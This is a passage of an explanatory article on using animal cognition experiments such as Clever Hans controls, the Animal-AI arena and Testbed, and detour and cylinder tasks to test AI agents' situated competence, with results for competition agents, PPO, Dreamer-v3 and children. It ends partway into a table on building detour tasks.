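# Using Animal Cognition Tests to Assess Situated Competence in AI Agents

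## What animal cognition tests measure and why they are given to AI agents

Animal cognition tests are nonverbal experiments that measure what an animal can perceive, remember or work out. A psychologist puts food behind a fence, under a cup or inside a tube, releases the animal and records what it does. Since 2019, researchers have rebuilt many of these experiments for AI agents, which are programs that receive observations of a real or simulated environment and choose actions in it. The researchers want to know which agents can cope with a barrier, a hidden object or a tool, and how they do it.

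The tests come from comparative cognition, the study of how different species perceive, learn, remember and solve problems, mostly through behavioural experiments. The field's central problem is that animals can't tell researchers how they solved a puzzle, as an adult human can, even if unreliably. Researchers have to infer what a crow remembers or understands from its behaviour. That inference is shaky because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* explains, very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

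Scrub jays show how hard it can be to infer what an animal understands from its behavior. These birds hide food to eat later, and a jay that has hidden food in front of another bird will often come back alone and move it. The jay may understand that the onlooker saw the hiding place and could steal the food, or it may only have learned to associate onlookers with theft, without understanding what another bird knows. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina describe a third possibility in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*. In 2012 Elske van der Vaart and colleagues programmed a simulated bird in which onlookers raised stress, and stress made the bird hide and re-hide food more often. The simulated bird behaved like real jays in the laboratory. This doesn't prove that real jays re-hide food only because of stress, but it makes re-hiding alone poor evidence that they think about other minds.

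### Telling an ability from a simpler rule

The rival explanation is usually associative learning, in which an animal learns to link one event with another, or an action with its result. A cat in a puzzle box tries various movements until one opens the door by accident. Over many trials it drops the useless movements and keeps the useful one, until it can open the box very quickly without necessarily understanding the latch. The psychologist Edward Thorndike called this strengthening of successful behaviour the law of effect.

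When two explanations fit the same behaviour, Morgan's Canon, named after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, favours the one that relies on "lower" mental faculties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers reject this principle, partly because nobody has a clear ranking of faculties from low to high, and partly because a simpler explanation isn't automatically likelier. The dispute matters much less once an experimenter finds a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

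In all the tests covered here, the experimenter imagines one agent that has the ability being tested and another that follows a simpler rule that works well enough in ordinary life, then builds a case where the two would act differently. Crows, for instance, drop nuts on roads and come back for the kernels. They may have learned that cars crack nuts, or they may have an inherited habit, older than cars, of dropping nuts from a height. An experimenter might be able to tell which by comparing how often crows drop nuts when a car is coming and when the road is empty, but not by simply watching more nuts fall. The season, the hour and the distance to the nearest nut tree would have to be the same in both conditions.

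Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. An animal that does not fetch hidden food may have forgotten it, but it may also be frightened, full or unable to get past the apparatus. So experimenters add a control task, which has the same layout and requires the same actions but does not require the ability under study. Here, the control would leave the food in plain view in the same spot. If the animal fetches visible food but not hidden food, it probably fails because the food is hidden. If it fetches neither, the experimenter can conclude almost nothing about its memory from its failure to fetch the hidden food.

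### Clever Hans

The classic demonstration of why controls matter is the case of Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof and appeared to read, do sums, keep track of the calendar and recognise musical notes. Von Osten sincerely believed in the horse's abilities, as did many educated visitors. *Clever Hans*, by Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who investigated the case, describes a long series of experiments, two of which were decisive.

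Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He showed Hans cards whose numbers no person present could see, and asked the horse to tap the number. Hans was right in 8% of 49 tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number. When von Osten asked the questions, Hans tapped 14 times for an 8 that von Osten had not seen, and 8 times for the same card after von Osten had looked at it. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer.

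A horse that can read numbers should do equally well whether or not the questioner knows the answer, while a horse that gets its answers from the questioner can succeed only when the questioner knows. In ordinary demonstrations the questioner knew the answer, so either kind of horse would have passed, and repeating them would have added no evidence that the horse could do arithmetic.

Pfungst's second control varied what Hans could see. He fitted large blinders and had the questioner stand either out of the horse's sight or within it. Hans answered 6% of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. Since he wore the blinders throughout, discomfort cannot account for the difference. (In another 11 tests Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had managed a glimpse.)

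An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had gone less well. Hans kept straining to see around them, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner. He answered correctly in 72% of those tests. Von Osten counted these as tests in which the horse could not see, which made it seem that Hans could answer about half the questions correctly without seeing the questioner, and so did not need visual cues. A control that only partly removes a cue can therefore support the wrong conclusion.

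Hans wasn't doing arithmetic, but he was very good at detecting slight movements by the questioner. After asking a question, the questioner involuntarily bent his head and trunk forward a little, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped.

Machines can also succeed for unexpected reasons. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (2025), Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz compared Hans with image-recognition networks that identify millions of objects, sometimes more accurately than people, but fail on pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. The networks had mostly relied on superficial features such as texture. The article also warns against the opposite mistake of concluding that a system lacks an ability when a badly designed test has hidden it.

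### Acting in a world and answering questions about it

Animal cognition tests measure an AI agent's situated competence, its ability to reach goals by perceiving and acting in an environment. This differs from the ability to answer questions about the physical world, though the two can look alike on a list of benchmarks.

*TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a question-answering test, with 410 questions about 200 videos of physical events and human activities. To answer one, a model might have to estimate from the video how fast a wrist is moving, look up the mass of a hand and calculate the kinetic energy. The best of the six models tested answered 50.38% of the questions correctly. The questions are hard, and many adults would do badly on them. But the model never has to move anything, and a wrong answer has no consequences inside the video. A crow can find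 food without being able to answer such questions.

*GroundAct* (2025) tests language models on action, using tasks that each consist of a starting state, an instruction and a list of conditions that must hold at the end. The agent passes only if its sequence of actions meets those conditions, so describing the solution correctly is not enough.

In people, the ability to talk sensibly about physical situations and the ability to act competently in them largely go together. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) offers a reason why AI could be different. Humans first learn how their surroundings work by interacting with them, and language builds on that knowledge, whereas much current AI starts with knowledge derived from language and builds everything else on it. If this is right, a person's sensible remarks about hidden objects are decent evidence that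 she could find one, but the same remarks from a language model are weaker evidence. Knowledge drawn from text may still help an agent act, and the way to find out how much is to put the agent in the situation and observe what it does.

### Two kinds of agent

Researchers have given animal tests mainly to two kinds of AI agent. The first is the reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect reward. It is usually also an embodied agent, meaning that it controls a physical or simulated body and sees only what that body's sensors provide. At each step it receives an observation, such as the view from a camera on its simulated body, and selects an action, such as turning left. Some actions bring a reward, which is a number, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. This resembles how Thorndike's cat learned because research on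 animal learning inspired the method. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and Dreamer-v3 are two algorithms often used in this work. PPO adjusts the agent's choice of actions directly, in small steps, while Dreamer-v3 also learns to predict what will follow from each action and trains on those predictions. Both reinforce actions that earned reward in the past, so a learned habit could always explain a success. A convincing test therefore has to differ from the training in a way that makes the habit fail.

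The second kind is the language-model agent. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, and many now accept images as well. It becomes an agent when other software gives it an observation, carries out its reply as an action and returns the next observation. The interface is everything between the model and the task, including how observations are shown, which actions exist, how much history the model can look back on and how many calls it gets. The interface itself can cause failures. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tries out each new model on a small set of practice tasks and fixes spurious failures before the real measurement begins, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A language-model agent may never have controlled a body before its first trial, but unlike an animal, it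 may well have been trained on descriptions of the very experiment it is about to take.

### Why the question matters now

Language-model agents have become very capable at some kinds of work. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that METR added to its list in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that its set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

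Such measurements are a poor guide to performance on other kinds of task. METR draws its time-horizon tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and cautions that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do everything a person can do in two hours. It calls AI capabilities "jagged" and expects horizons across economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Nobody can tell from a software time horizon whether an agent will walk round a fence, which takes a person a few seconds, or whether it will look for an object that has rolled out of sight or choose a tool that works.

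Animal experiments are well suited to filling this gap because they need no language and researchers have long been improving them. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a simulated arena for such tests, points out that comparative psychologists have had a century to remove confounding factors and adapt standard tasks to very different species. An AI agent is more unusual than any of those species, so testing it will require some new adaptations.

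Three families of test have received most of the attention, and each is designed to distinguish agents that have an ability from agents that follow a simple rule. In a detour task, the agent can reach its goal only by first moving or reaching away from it, so heading straight for the goal fails. Object permanence tests measure whether an agent treats a hidden object as still existing at a definite place, and an agent that pursues only what it can see will fail them. Causal reasoning tests use traps, strings and tools, such as a tube with a hole that food falls into if the animal moves it the wrong way. They are designed to detect agents that simply repeat whatever movement worked last time.

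## How an animal experiment becomes a task in a simulated arena

The Animal-AI Environment is free software for adapting animal experiments to test AI agents. Psychologists and AI researchers, many of them at the University of Cambridge and Imperial College London, released it in 2019. In 2025, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues described a much-revised version in a second paper, *The Animal-AI Environment*. The basic rules have stayed the same, but some useful features were added only after the first round of tests.

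### The arena and the agent's body

The arena is a fenced square, 40 units on each side. The agent is a ball one unit across, which in the newer version appears as a hedgehog, a panda or a pig. It has no limbs and can't jump or pick anything up, but it can climb ramps and push loose objects by moving into them.

At each time step, the agent receives a picture of what lies in front of it and chooses one of nine actions. It can go forwards, go backwards or do neither, and it can combine any of these with a left turn, a right turn or no turn. Each turn is 6 degrees, so the agent needs 15 steps to face sideways and 30 to see what is behind it. Looking around therefore takes the agent a good deal of time, whereas an animal can glance over its shoulder with almost no effort.

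The agents in the main experiments saw a coarse picture, 84 or 64 pixels on a side, though experimenters can set it anywhere from 4 to 512. Experimenters can also replace the picture with "rays", lines that fan out in front of the agent. Each ray gives the kind of object it hits and the distance to it. An agent with rays never has to learn what food looks like, which gives it a considerable head start over an agent that gets only pixels.

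The arena's walls, tunnels and ramps are fixed, and the walls and tunnels can be opaque or transparent. The agent can push blocks of two weights, hollow boxes, and blocks shaped like a U, an L or a J, which can serve as tools. A game engine computes gravity, friction and collisions, so balls roll down ramps and fall off ledges.

Spheres represent food, and bigger ones are worth more. In the usual colours, a green sphere adds reward and ends the episode, which is one attempt at one task. A yellow sphere adds reward and normally lets the episode continue, while a red one subtracts reward and ends it. Some ground is also dangerous. A death zone, like a pit or trap in an animal experiment, subtracts 1 from the agent's reward and ends the episode. A hot zone, modelled on an electrified floor, reduces reward ten times as fast as the passing of time does.

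### Replacing the experimenter

During a test in an animal laboratory, the experimenter may hold the animal back, lower a screen, or remove one bowl once the animal has chosen the other. Nobody can intervene like this in the simulated arena. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) explains that the experimenter sets everything up beforehand in a configuration file, and the episode then runs on physics and the agent's own actions. The designers therefore had to find a substitute for each thing an experimenter does during a test.

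Hunger was the simplest condition to reproduce. Laboratories often withhold food before a test so that the animal will want to reach it quickly, and the arena encourages an agent to be quick by deducting a little reward at every step. Instead of using a screen to hide objects, the experimenter can switch off the lights for chosen steps, so the agent sees only black while the objects keep moving. For a forced choice, the agent starts on a raised platform. It can drop off either side but can't climb back up, so its first choice is final.

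The earlier version had no way to hold the agent back, as experimenters do with animals, so an agent might have turned away before the food rolled out of sight. If it then failed to find the food, it might have forgotten where the food went or never have seen it go. In the newer version, the experimenter can freeze the agent for a set number of steps, during which it watches the arena and loses no reward.

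Experimenters who hide food from animals have to worry that the animal will find it by smell. The simulated arena has no odors, so it also removes this problem.

Tests of delayed gratification are one example. In an experiment with great apes, people slowly added food to a bowl, and the apes got more if they waited to take it. In the arena version, a green sphere sits within easy reach while a yellow one rolls slowly towards the agent down a ramp or a rail. Taking the green sphere ends the episode, so the agent earns more by waiting for the yellow sphere and taking the green one last. The rules attached to each colour replace the person who added the food.

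### From reward to pass or fail

An agent's reward starts at 0 and falls by 1/t at each step, where t is the number of steps allowed. Its final reward is therefore

R = V − s/t

where V is the total value of what it touched and s is the number of steps it used. Suppose the limit is 250 steps and the agent reaches a goal worth 1 at step 100. It has lost 100/250, or 0.4, so it finishes with 0.6. If it had wandered about until time ran out, it would have finished with −1. If it had rolled into a death zone at step 100, it would have finished with −1.4. (The experimenter can also set no time limit, and then reward doesn't fall with time.)

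The experimenter turns this number into success or failure by setting a pass mark. The agent that scored 0.6 passes if the mark is 0.5, which requires arriving by step 125, but fails if the mark is 0.7, which requires arriving by step 75.

The pass mark also determines what the task measures. In the delayed gratification task, suppose both spheres are worth 1 and the limit is 250 steps. An impatient agent that grabs the green sphere at step 25 scores 0.9, while a patient one that waits for the yellow sphere and takes the green one at step 125 scores 1.5. A pass mark of 1.2 separates them, but both would pass at 0.5, so the task would not test patience. Crosby and colleagues generally set their marks so that an agent passes if it collects all the food it can within the time limit.

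A pass mark discards a lot of information. An agent that was moving slowly but steadily towards the right place when time ran out fails, and so does one that was spinning in a corner. The software also records the agent's position at every step, so researchers can look at its path to investigate why it failed.

### The Animal-AI Testbed

The main collection of ready-made tests is the Animal-AI Testbed. It has 10 levels of 30 tasks each, and every task has 3 variants, for a total of 900 configurations.

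| Level | Name | What the agent faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food retrieval | Food in an open arena |
| 2 | Preferences | Choices between rewards, including delayed ones |
| 3 | Static obstacles | Food partly or wholly behind objects |
| 4 | Avoidance | Food near things that cost reward |
| 5 | Spatial reasoning and support | Food whose place the agent must infer, or food resting on other objects |
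| 6 | Generalisation | Earlier kinds of task with new colours or shapes |
| 7 | Internal modelling | Earlier kinds of task with the lights going out |
| 8 | Object permanence and working memory | Food that moves out of sight |
| 9 | Numerosity and advanced preferences | Choices between different amounts of food |
| 10 | Causal reasoning | Food the agent can get only by moving other objects |

The three variants differ in small ways, such as where the agent starts or how big the food is. They serve the same purpose as repeated trials with one animal. An agent that passes one variant and fails the other two probably either got lucky or has a habit that happens to suit that layout.

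The early levels are useful mainly for interpreting the later ones. If an agent can't reach food in an empty arena, its failure to find food behind a wall isn't evidence about its memory. Most of the tasks come from published animal experiments, but Levels 6 and 7 are aimed specifically at AI. An agent may learn to depend on a wall being grey, so Level 6 includes walls of other colours.

### The 2019 competition

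The Testbed began as the hidden tests in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that ran from July to November 2019. The sixty teams that entered were given the arena and all the objects and could build any training tasks they liked, but they did not see the tests. The organisers' instructions described the ten test categories and included simple example layouts for the first seven, with a warning that an agent that solved every example perfectly might still fail tests in those categories.

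The organisers kept the tests secret because comparative psychologists usually want to know what an animal does the first time it meets a problem, before it can learn a working habit through practice. AI researchers more often train an agent on thousands of examples of a problem and then test it on more examples of the same kind.

The 2019 *Animal-AI Environment* paper includes a small experiment that shows how much the choice of test mazes matters. Beyret and colleagues trained one PPO agent on mazes with a two-by-two layout and another on arenas with randomly placed walls that didn't form a maze. They tested both on four kinds of maze. The maze-trained agent solved 99% of the two-by-two mazes and the other agent solved 64%. The figures were 78% and 70% on three-by-three mazes, 55% and 53% on scrambled mazes, and 41% and 39% on circular mazes. A researcher who tested only on two-by-two mazes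 would have concluded that the first agent was far better at finding its way, when most of its advantage came from familiarity with one kind of maze.

During the competition, teams could submit an agent to a server that ran it on the hidden tests and returned its score in each category. A team could therefore keep whatever changes raised its score without ever seeing a task. This is much weaker practice than training on the tests, but it means the final evaluation wasn't quite the agents' first encounter with them.

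Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent called Trrrrr, which used a version of PPO with a form of memory. Makoviichuk built training arenas and adjusted the training after watching how the agent behaved. For instance, Trrrrr earned a small reward for moving upwards, which made it seek out ramps. That helped with some tasks, but on at least one later test the agent circled on a large ramp instead of looking for hidden food.

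The best agents reliably solved every variant of a task only among the introductory tasks and some of the mazes. According to the results page of the Animal-AI Olympics, the top ten teams averaged 100% on tasks that placed food directly in front of the agent and 34% on delayed gratification.

The organisers also ran a simple hand-written program for comparison. It added up the colours on the left and right of its picture and steered towards food and away from danger. This kind of program, called a heuristic agent, follows fixed rules and lacks the abilities under study, so its score is roughly what an agent can get without them. It passed 41.1% of the tasks about amounts of food. The entries that beat it overall averaged 40.7% on the same tasks, and the best of them reached 50%. More food usually means more coloured pixels, so a program can steer towards the larger amount without counting.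 The entrants' scores on these tasks therefore give almost no reason to think that any of their agents could compare numbers.

The program did even better, relative to the other entries, on tasks involving gravity. It passed 40.7% of them, while the entries that beat it overall averaged 30.6%. When the organisers watched the agents, they found that many didn't recognise food in the upper half of their picture. Their training had mostly put food on the ground. Someone looking only at the scores might have mistaken this more basic problem for a failure to understand falling or support.

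### Children in the same arena

The 2019 paper put human performance on the tests at close to 100%, but nobody had yet tested people systematically. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) tested children aged 6 to 10. The researchers picked four tasks at random from each level, leaving out any that would not run easily in a web browser, and turned the 40 tasks into an online game. The children watched a two-minute video, practised in a tutorial and then played the levels in order, steering with the arrow keys.

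Fifty-nine children finished all 40 tasks. The researchers dropped 7 who had failed more than two of the four easiest tasks, leaving 52. Some of the 7 may have had a browser crash. The researchers applied the same rule to the competition entries, and 30 agents remained. As a share of the maximum possible points, the children averaged 0.605 and the agents 0.341.

The children did significantly better on eight of the ten levels. There was no significant difference on the other two, food retrieval and preferences. Older children didn't clearly outscore younger ones, but the sample included only 7 six-year-olds, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Experience with joystick-controlled video games seemed to matter more than age.

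The average child scored well below 100%, and below the average pass mark, although at least six children passed each task. Some of the difficulty came from the game itself. For instance, the children did badly on the arena's string-pulling tasks, even though human infants can solve a physical version at about 42 weeks. A low score in the arena therefore doesn't by itself show that a child or an AI agent lacks the ability the original animal experiment measured.

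The two best agents, Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, each did about as well overall as a child at the 22nd percentile. Both beat the average child on three of the four food-retrieval tasks and on two simple Y-shaped mazes. They also did surprisingly well in the dark, where both beat the average child on two of the four tasks and each passed one of the remaining two. But the agents received their speed directly as numbers, while the children had to read it off a display, so the agents' advantage in the dark may have had little to do with remembering the room.

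The delayed gratification results show why passing one task is weak evidence of a general ability. Ironbar passed the version with the lights on but failed the one where the lights went out at intervals, while Trrrrr did the reverse. An agent that could wait for a better reward should have a decent chance of passing both. The researchers suspected that each agent had passed because of some detail of the layout, and that neither had a general ability to wait.

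The comparison was also uneven in other ways. The children had twice as much time, because five adults in a pilot study couldn't solve several tasks within the agents' limit. Under the scoring rule, doubling the time limit also halves the penalty for each step. The children could learn from one level to the next, whereas the agents had finished learning before the test began. The children also played at home, so it isn't known how many had help from a parent or an older sibling. These differences make the exact size of the gap hard to interpret. They matter less for the pattern across levels, because the children had the extra time on every level but no significant lead on the first two.

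### PPO and Dreamer-v3 on the Testbed

After the competition, the organisers published all 900 tests, so anyone could train on them. Voudouris and colleagues did so for the 2025 *Animal-AI Environment* paper, using PPO and Dreamer-v3. Training began with one variant of each Level 1 task, and each later stage added one variant of each task from the next level. Each stage lasted 2 million steps. By the tenth stage, the agents were training on 300 tests, and they then trained on those for another 5 million steps, which brought the total to 25 million steps per agent. The researchers then tested both agents on all 900 tests, including the 300 used in training.

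They added two baselines, a random agent and a new heuristic agent. The random agent was there to measure how often aimless movement would pass a test, which is hard to calculate for such a complicated arena. It picked one of the nine actions at random, repeated it for about five steps and then picked again. The heuristic agent used rays to head for food. When stuck, it moved forwards and to one side until it was free.

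The table gives the place each agent took, or would have taken, among 64 in the competition. It also gives each agent's odds of passing relative to the random agent's.

| Player | Training steps | Practised on Testbed tasks | Place | Odds of passing, relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trrrrr | 70 million | No | 1st | 22.1 |
| ironbar | 20 million | No | 2nd | 21.9 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 25 million | Yes | 25th | 6.5 |
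| Heuristic agent | None | No | 27th | 6.2 |
| Random agent | None | No | 60th | 1 |
| PPO | 25 million | Yes | 61st | 0.6 |
| Children aged 6 to 10 | None | No | – | 47.2 |

Odds are passes divided by failures, so odds 47 times as high don't mean 47 times as many passes. If random movement passed 5% of the tasks, or 1 pass for every 19 failures, multiplying those odds by 47 would give 47 passes for every 19 failures, a pass rate of about 71%. Dreamer-v3's pass rate would be about 25%. PPO's odds were lower than the random agent's, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

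Dreamer-v3's result looks poor. It had practised on a third of the tests and the rest were close variants, so unfamiliar tasks can't explain most of its failures. It also did hardly better than the heuristic agent, which followed a few hand-written rules, although that agent had the advantage of ray input and didn't have to learn to see.

The table does not rank algorithms, though. Trrrrr and ironbar, which came first and second, both used customised versions of PPO, the same basic algorithm as the agent that came 61st. Beyret and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a score in this arena depends on both the algorithm and its training tasks, and that their effects can't be separated from the score alone. The number of training steps doesn't explain the gap, since ironbar trained for fewer steps than the PPO agent in 61st place. The top two agents had somewhat sharper images and, probably more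 importantly, training that their developers had designed for them.

Training in the later run, by contrast, followed a fixed timetable. Each of the first ten stages lasted 2 million steps whether or not the agent had mastered it, and the hardest tasks did not appear until the tenth. Seven million steps then remained for 300 tasks, about 23,000 each. If an attempt lasts 250 steps, that is fewer than a hundred attempts per task, which isn't much for agents that learn by trial and error.

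Two simpler experiments in the same paper support the idea that the training was at fault. In the first, the agent had to collect ten pieces of food dropped by a tree. After a million steps of practice, both PPO and Dreamer-v3 did much better than the random agent, so both can learn to see and move in the arena. The second was a version of the box in which laboratory animals press a lever for food, with a button instead of a lever. PPO never learned to press the button when it started from random places. The researchers then tried a method animal trainers call shaping, starting the agent right in front of the button and gradually moving the starting point further away. With shaping, PPO solved the task some of the time, though not reliably more often than chance. Dreamer-v3 learned the task without shaping but did better with it. A better sequence of tasks might well raise both agents' scores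 on the Testbed, but Voudouris and colleagues left that for later work.

So the run is good evidence that 25 million steps on this training schedule weren't enough, but only limited evidence of what PPO or Dreamer-v3 could learn. This is especially true of PPO's more advanced abilities, because PPO scored at or near chance on most levels, and an agent that struggles with basic tasks will fail the harder ones whether or not it can remember a hidden object.

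An agent's successes can also be misleading. The heuristic agent did well on Level 7, which is meant to test whether an agent keeps a model of its surroundings when the lights go out, even though it has no such model. In many of these tasks the lights come back on at intervals, so it may have just resumed heading for the food each time. Dreamer-v3 also beat chance on this level, but that isn't evidence of an internal model unless it did something the heuristic agent couldn't.

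### The environment since the competition

The newer version of the arena has laboratory equipment that the 2019 version lacked, including food dispensers, buttons that release food, and signs that show when food is coming. Some food gains or loses value over time. In November 2024, the Animal-AI project began work on a browser version, which should make it easier to test people. Researchers have also put language models in the arena.

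Publishing the Testbed made it less useful for testing new agents, since developers can now train on every task in it, so Crosby and colleagues planned a new set of hidden tasks. Beyret and colleagues had asked that, once the tests were public, developers disclose how they trained their agents, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a high score reflects a general skill or practice on these tasks.

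The Testbed also covers too many abilities, with too few tasks for each, to settle what any one agent can do. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues acknowledged that their 40-task comparison couldn't support firm conclusions about any single ability. Researchers have since built much larger sets of tasks around narrower questions, including more than 12,000 on object permanence. With that many tasks, they can change one feature at a time, such as the colour of a wall or the side on which the food disappears, and find out which changes make an agent fail.

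## Detour tasks: reaching a goal by first moving away from it

For more than a century, psychologists have studied detour tasks, in which the straight path to a goal is blocked. In one early experiment, Leonard Hobhouse let dogs see their owner through a window. To reach him, they had to turn away from the window and use the door. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, counted at least 127 studies of at least 96 species, but found surprisingly little agreement about what an animal needs in order to succeed.

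### The barrier and the cylinder

The best-known barrier experiments are those of the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who tested chimpanzees, dogs and chickens in the early twentieth century. He put food behind a wire fence and the animal in front of it. The chimpanzees and dogs usually went round the end of the fence, while the chickens often tried to get straight through the wire. Köhler thought that an animal needs no experience to head straight for food it can see, but that an animal that walks away from the food at once may have worked out the route beforehand. His results don't settle what chickens can do, because later experimenters saw chicks only a few days old make very good detours.

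In the cylinder task, the animal has to reach round an obstacle rather than walk round it. A hollow tube, open at both ends, lies across the animal's path with food in the middle. The animal first practises with an opaque tube until it reliably takes the food through one of the ends. The experimenter swaps in a transparent tube of the same shape, usually for ten trials, and records what the animal touches first. Going in through an end counts as correct, and touching the front of the tube first counts as an error. The animal normally gets the food either way, so an error delays it only briefly.

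Practice with the opaque tube helps researchers interpret failures. An animal that has passed this stage can make the necessary movement and wants the food. If it then bumps into the transparent tube, the cause is probably either the sight of the food or the unfamiliar surface.

### What success may require

To solve a detour task, an animal may need to hold back from reaching directly for the food. Cats, dogs, mice, chickens and human infants all tend to do better with an opaque barrier than with a transparent one of the same shape. If the main difficulty were finding the way round, hiding the food should not make the task easier. Several species also do better when the food is further away, perhaps because it is less tempting.

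An animal may also need to know that a transparent surface can block its way. Such surfaces are rare in nature, and an animal that touches one for the first time feels a barrier where it sees an open path. Human infants get much better at reaching around transparent barriers between about 6 and 12 months of age. Adele Diamond, a developmental psychologist, found that infants she tested every two weeks succeeded two to four weeks earlier than infants without that practice. So the improvement can't come only from a general increase in self-control as the brain matures.

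Research on marmosets suggests that transferring a solution from one barrier to another is another separate skill. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobe, did badly with a transparent box but overcame the problem after a lot of training with an opaque one. Monkeys with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex learned to reach round the opaque box but had trouble doing the same with the transparent one. Both groups would score low on a simple transparent-box test, but for different reasons.

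Route planning matters most when the food disappears from view along the way. In one test, octopuses saw food behind a barrier, swam or crawled into an opaque corridor and had to choose between two exits. They chose correctly about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Chicks have solved a similar problem, in which they had to turn away from the goal and pick one of four compartments, two of which led to it.

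These animals may have succeeded without keeping the goal in mind or planning a route. Richard Walker and Orazio Miglino gave the chicks' problem to robots that had no built-in map or other internal record of where the goal was, and 22 of 24 robots chose a suitable compartment by exploring and reacting to what their sensors picked up. Kabadayi and colleagues point out that this shows only that the problem can be solved without such a record, not how chicks solve it.

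### The 36-species comparison

The cylinder became popular partly because so many species can attempt it. In *The evolution of self-control*, MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks they described as measures of self-control. Of these, 439 animals from 32 species did the cylinder task, with ten trials each on a transparent cylinder. The other task, A-not-B, tests whether an animal will stop searching a place that used to contain food.

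Species with bigger brains generally did better. Absolute brain volume accounted for 43% to 60% of the variation between species in cylinder scores and in a score that combined the two tasks. Brain volume relative to body size accounted for only 3% of the variation in the combined score. The cylinder scores also seemed reliable. For five species, researchers at different sites tested separate groups of animals, and their results had a correlation of 0.95.

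But the sample included only seven bird species, and none of the crows and ravens that do well on many other cognitive tests. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, used the same cylinder procedure with 5 ravens, 10 jackdaws and 10 New Caledonian crows. The table compares these birds' scores with some of the highest from the earlier study.

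| Species | Correct on the transparent cylinder | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1% | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341.3 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 |
| Western scrub jay | 76.7% | 2.9 |

Ravens matched chimpanzees, although a raven's brain is about one twenty-fifth the size. Brain volume still predicted scores among the ten bird species in the two studies, so the original pattern wasn't just an accident, but it doesn't hold across birds and mammals together. One suggestion was that the number of neurons matters more than brain volume, since birds like ravens have very densely packed neurons. Parrots are a problem for this idea because they have similarly high numbers of neurons in the relevant part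 of the brain but did poorly on the cylinder task.

The parrots' results also raise doubts about the task. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) notes that parrots are among the best animals at turning down a small reward now to get a bigger one later. An animal that can do that isn't impulsive in general, so a low cylinder score must have a narrower cause.

Experience with transparent objects is one possible explanation for the differences between bird species. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues examined the earlier bird results trial by trial and found that zebra finches, song sparrows, swamp sparrows and orange-winged amazons all improved over the ten trials. In another study, Clark's nutcrackers did better in the last five trials than in the first five. People and animals usually improve little, if at all, on other tests of holding back an action, so these birds were probably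 learning about the clear tube. The ravens, jackdaws and crows, which had encountered transparent surfaces since they were young, showed no such improvement.

The 2014 comparison may therefore have confused species' differences in self-restraint with differences in how much they already knew about transparent surfaces. It isn't clear how much this affected the mammals, because Kabadayi and colleagues had trial-by-trial results only for the birds. The scoring rule also treated some actions as a lack of restraint even though they weren't failed grabs at the food, such as when a few of the crows and jackdaws nudged the tube or seemed to examine how it was attached.

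Researchers also disagree about what to call the ability. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objected that the results offered no insight into the evolution of self-control. Self-control is usually defined as giving up something good now for something better later, and an animal that bangs into a tube has given up nothing. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues agreed and called the ability "motor self-regulation", which means suppressing an unhelpful movement.

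In *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) reanalysed seven primate species' scores on five tasks that other researchers had used to test inhibition. Scores for waiting for a delayed reward and for the A-not-B task formed one group. Scores for reaching round a clear panel, choosing the right swing door and a task about moved cups formed the other. Dunbar and Shultz think the second group might be better described as tests of detours or causal reasoning. Seven species is a small number for this kind of analysis, and the cylinder task wasn't included, but the result is another reason not to read a detour score as a measure of self-control.

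### Building a detour for an AI agent

The Animal-AI arena can reproduce both kinds of detour. A wall between the agent and the food replaces Köhler's fence. For the cylinder task, the experimenter puts food in a transparent tunnel whose openings face sideways, as Crosby and colleagues did in the Testbed. The experimenter can change what blocks the way while keeping the food, the starting point and the shortest safe route the same.

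| What lies between agent and food | Is the food visible? | Result of going straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | The agent gets the food |
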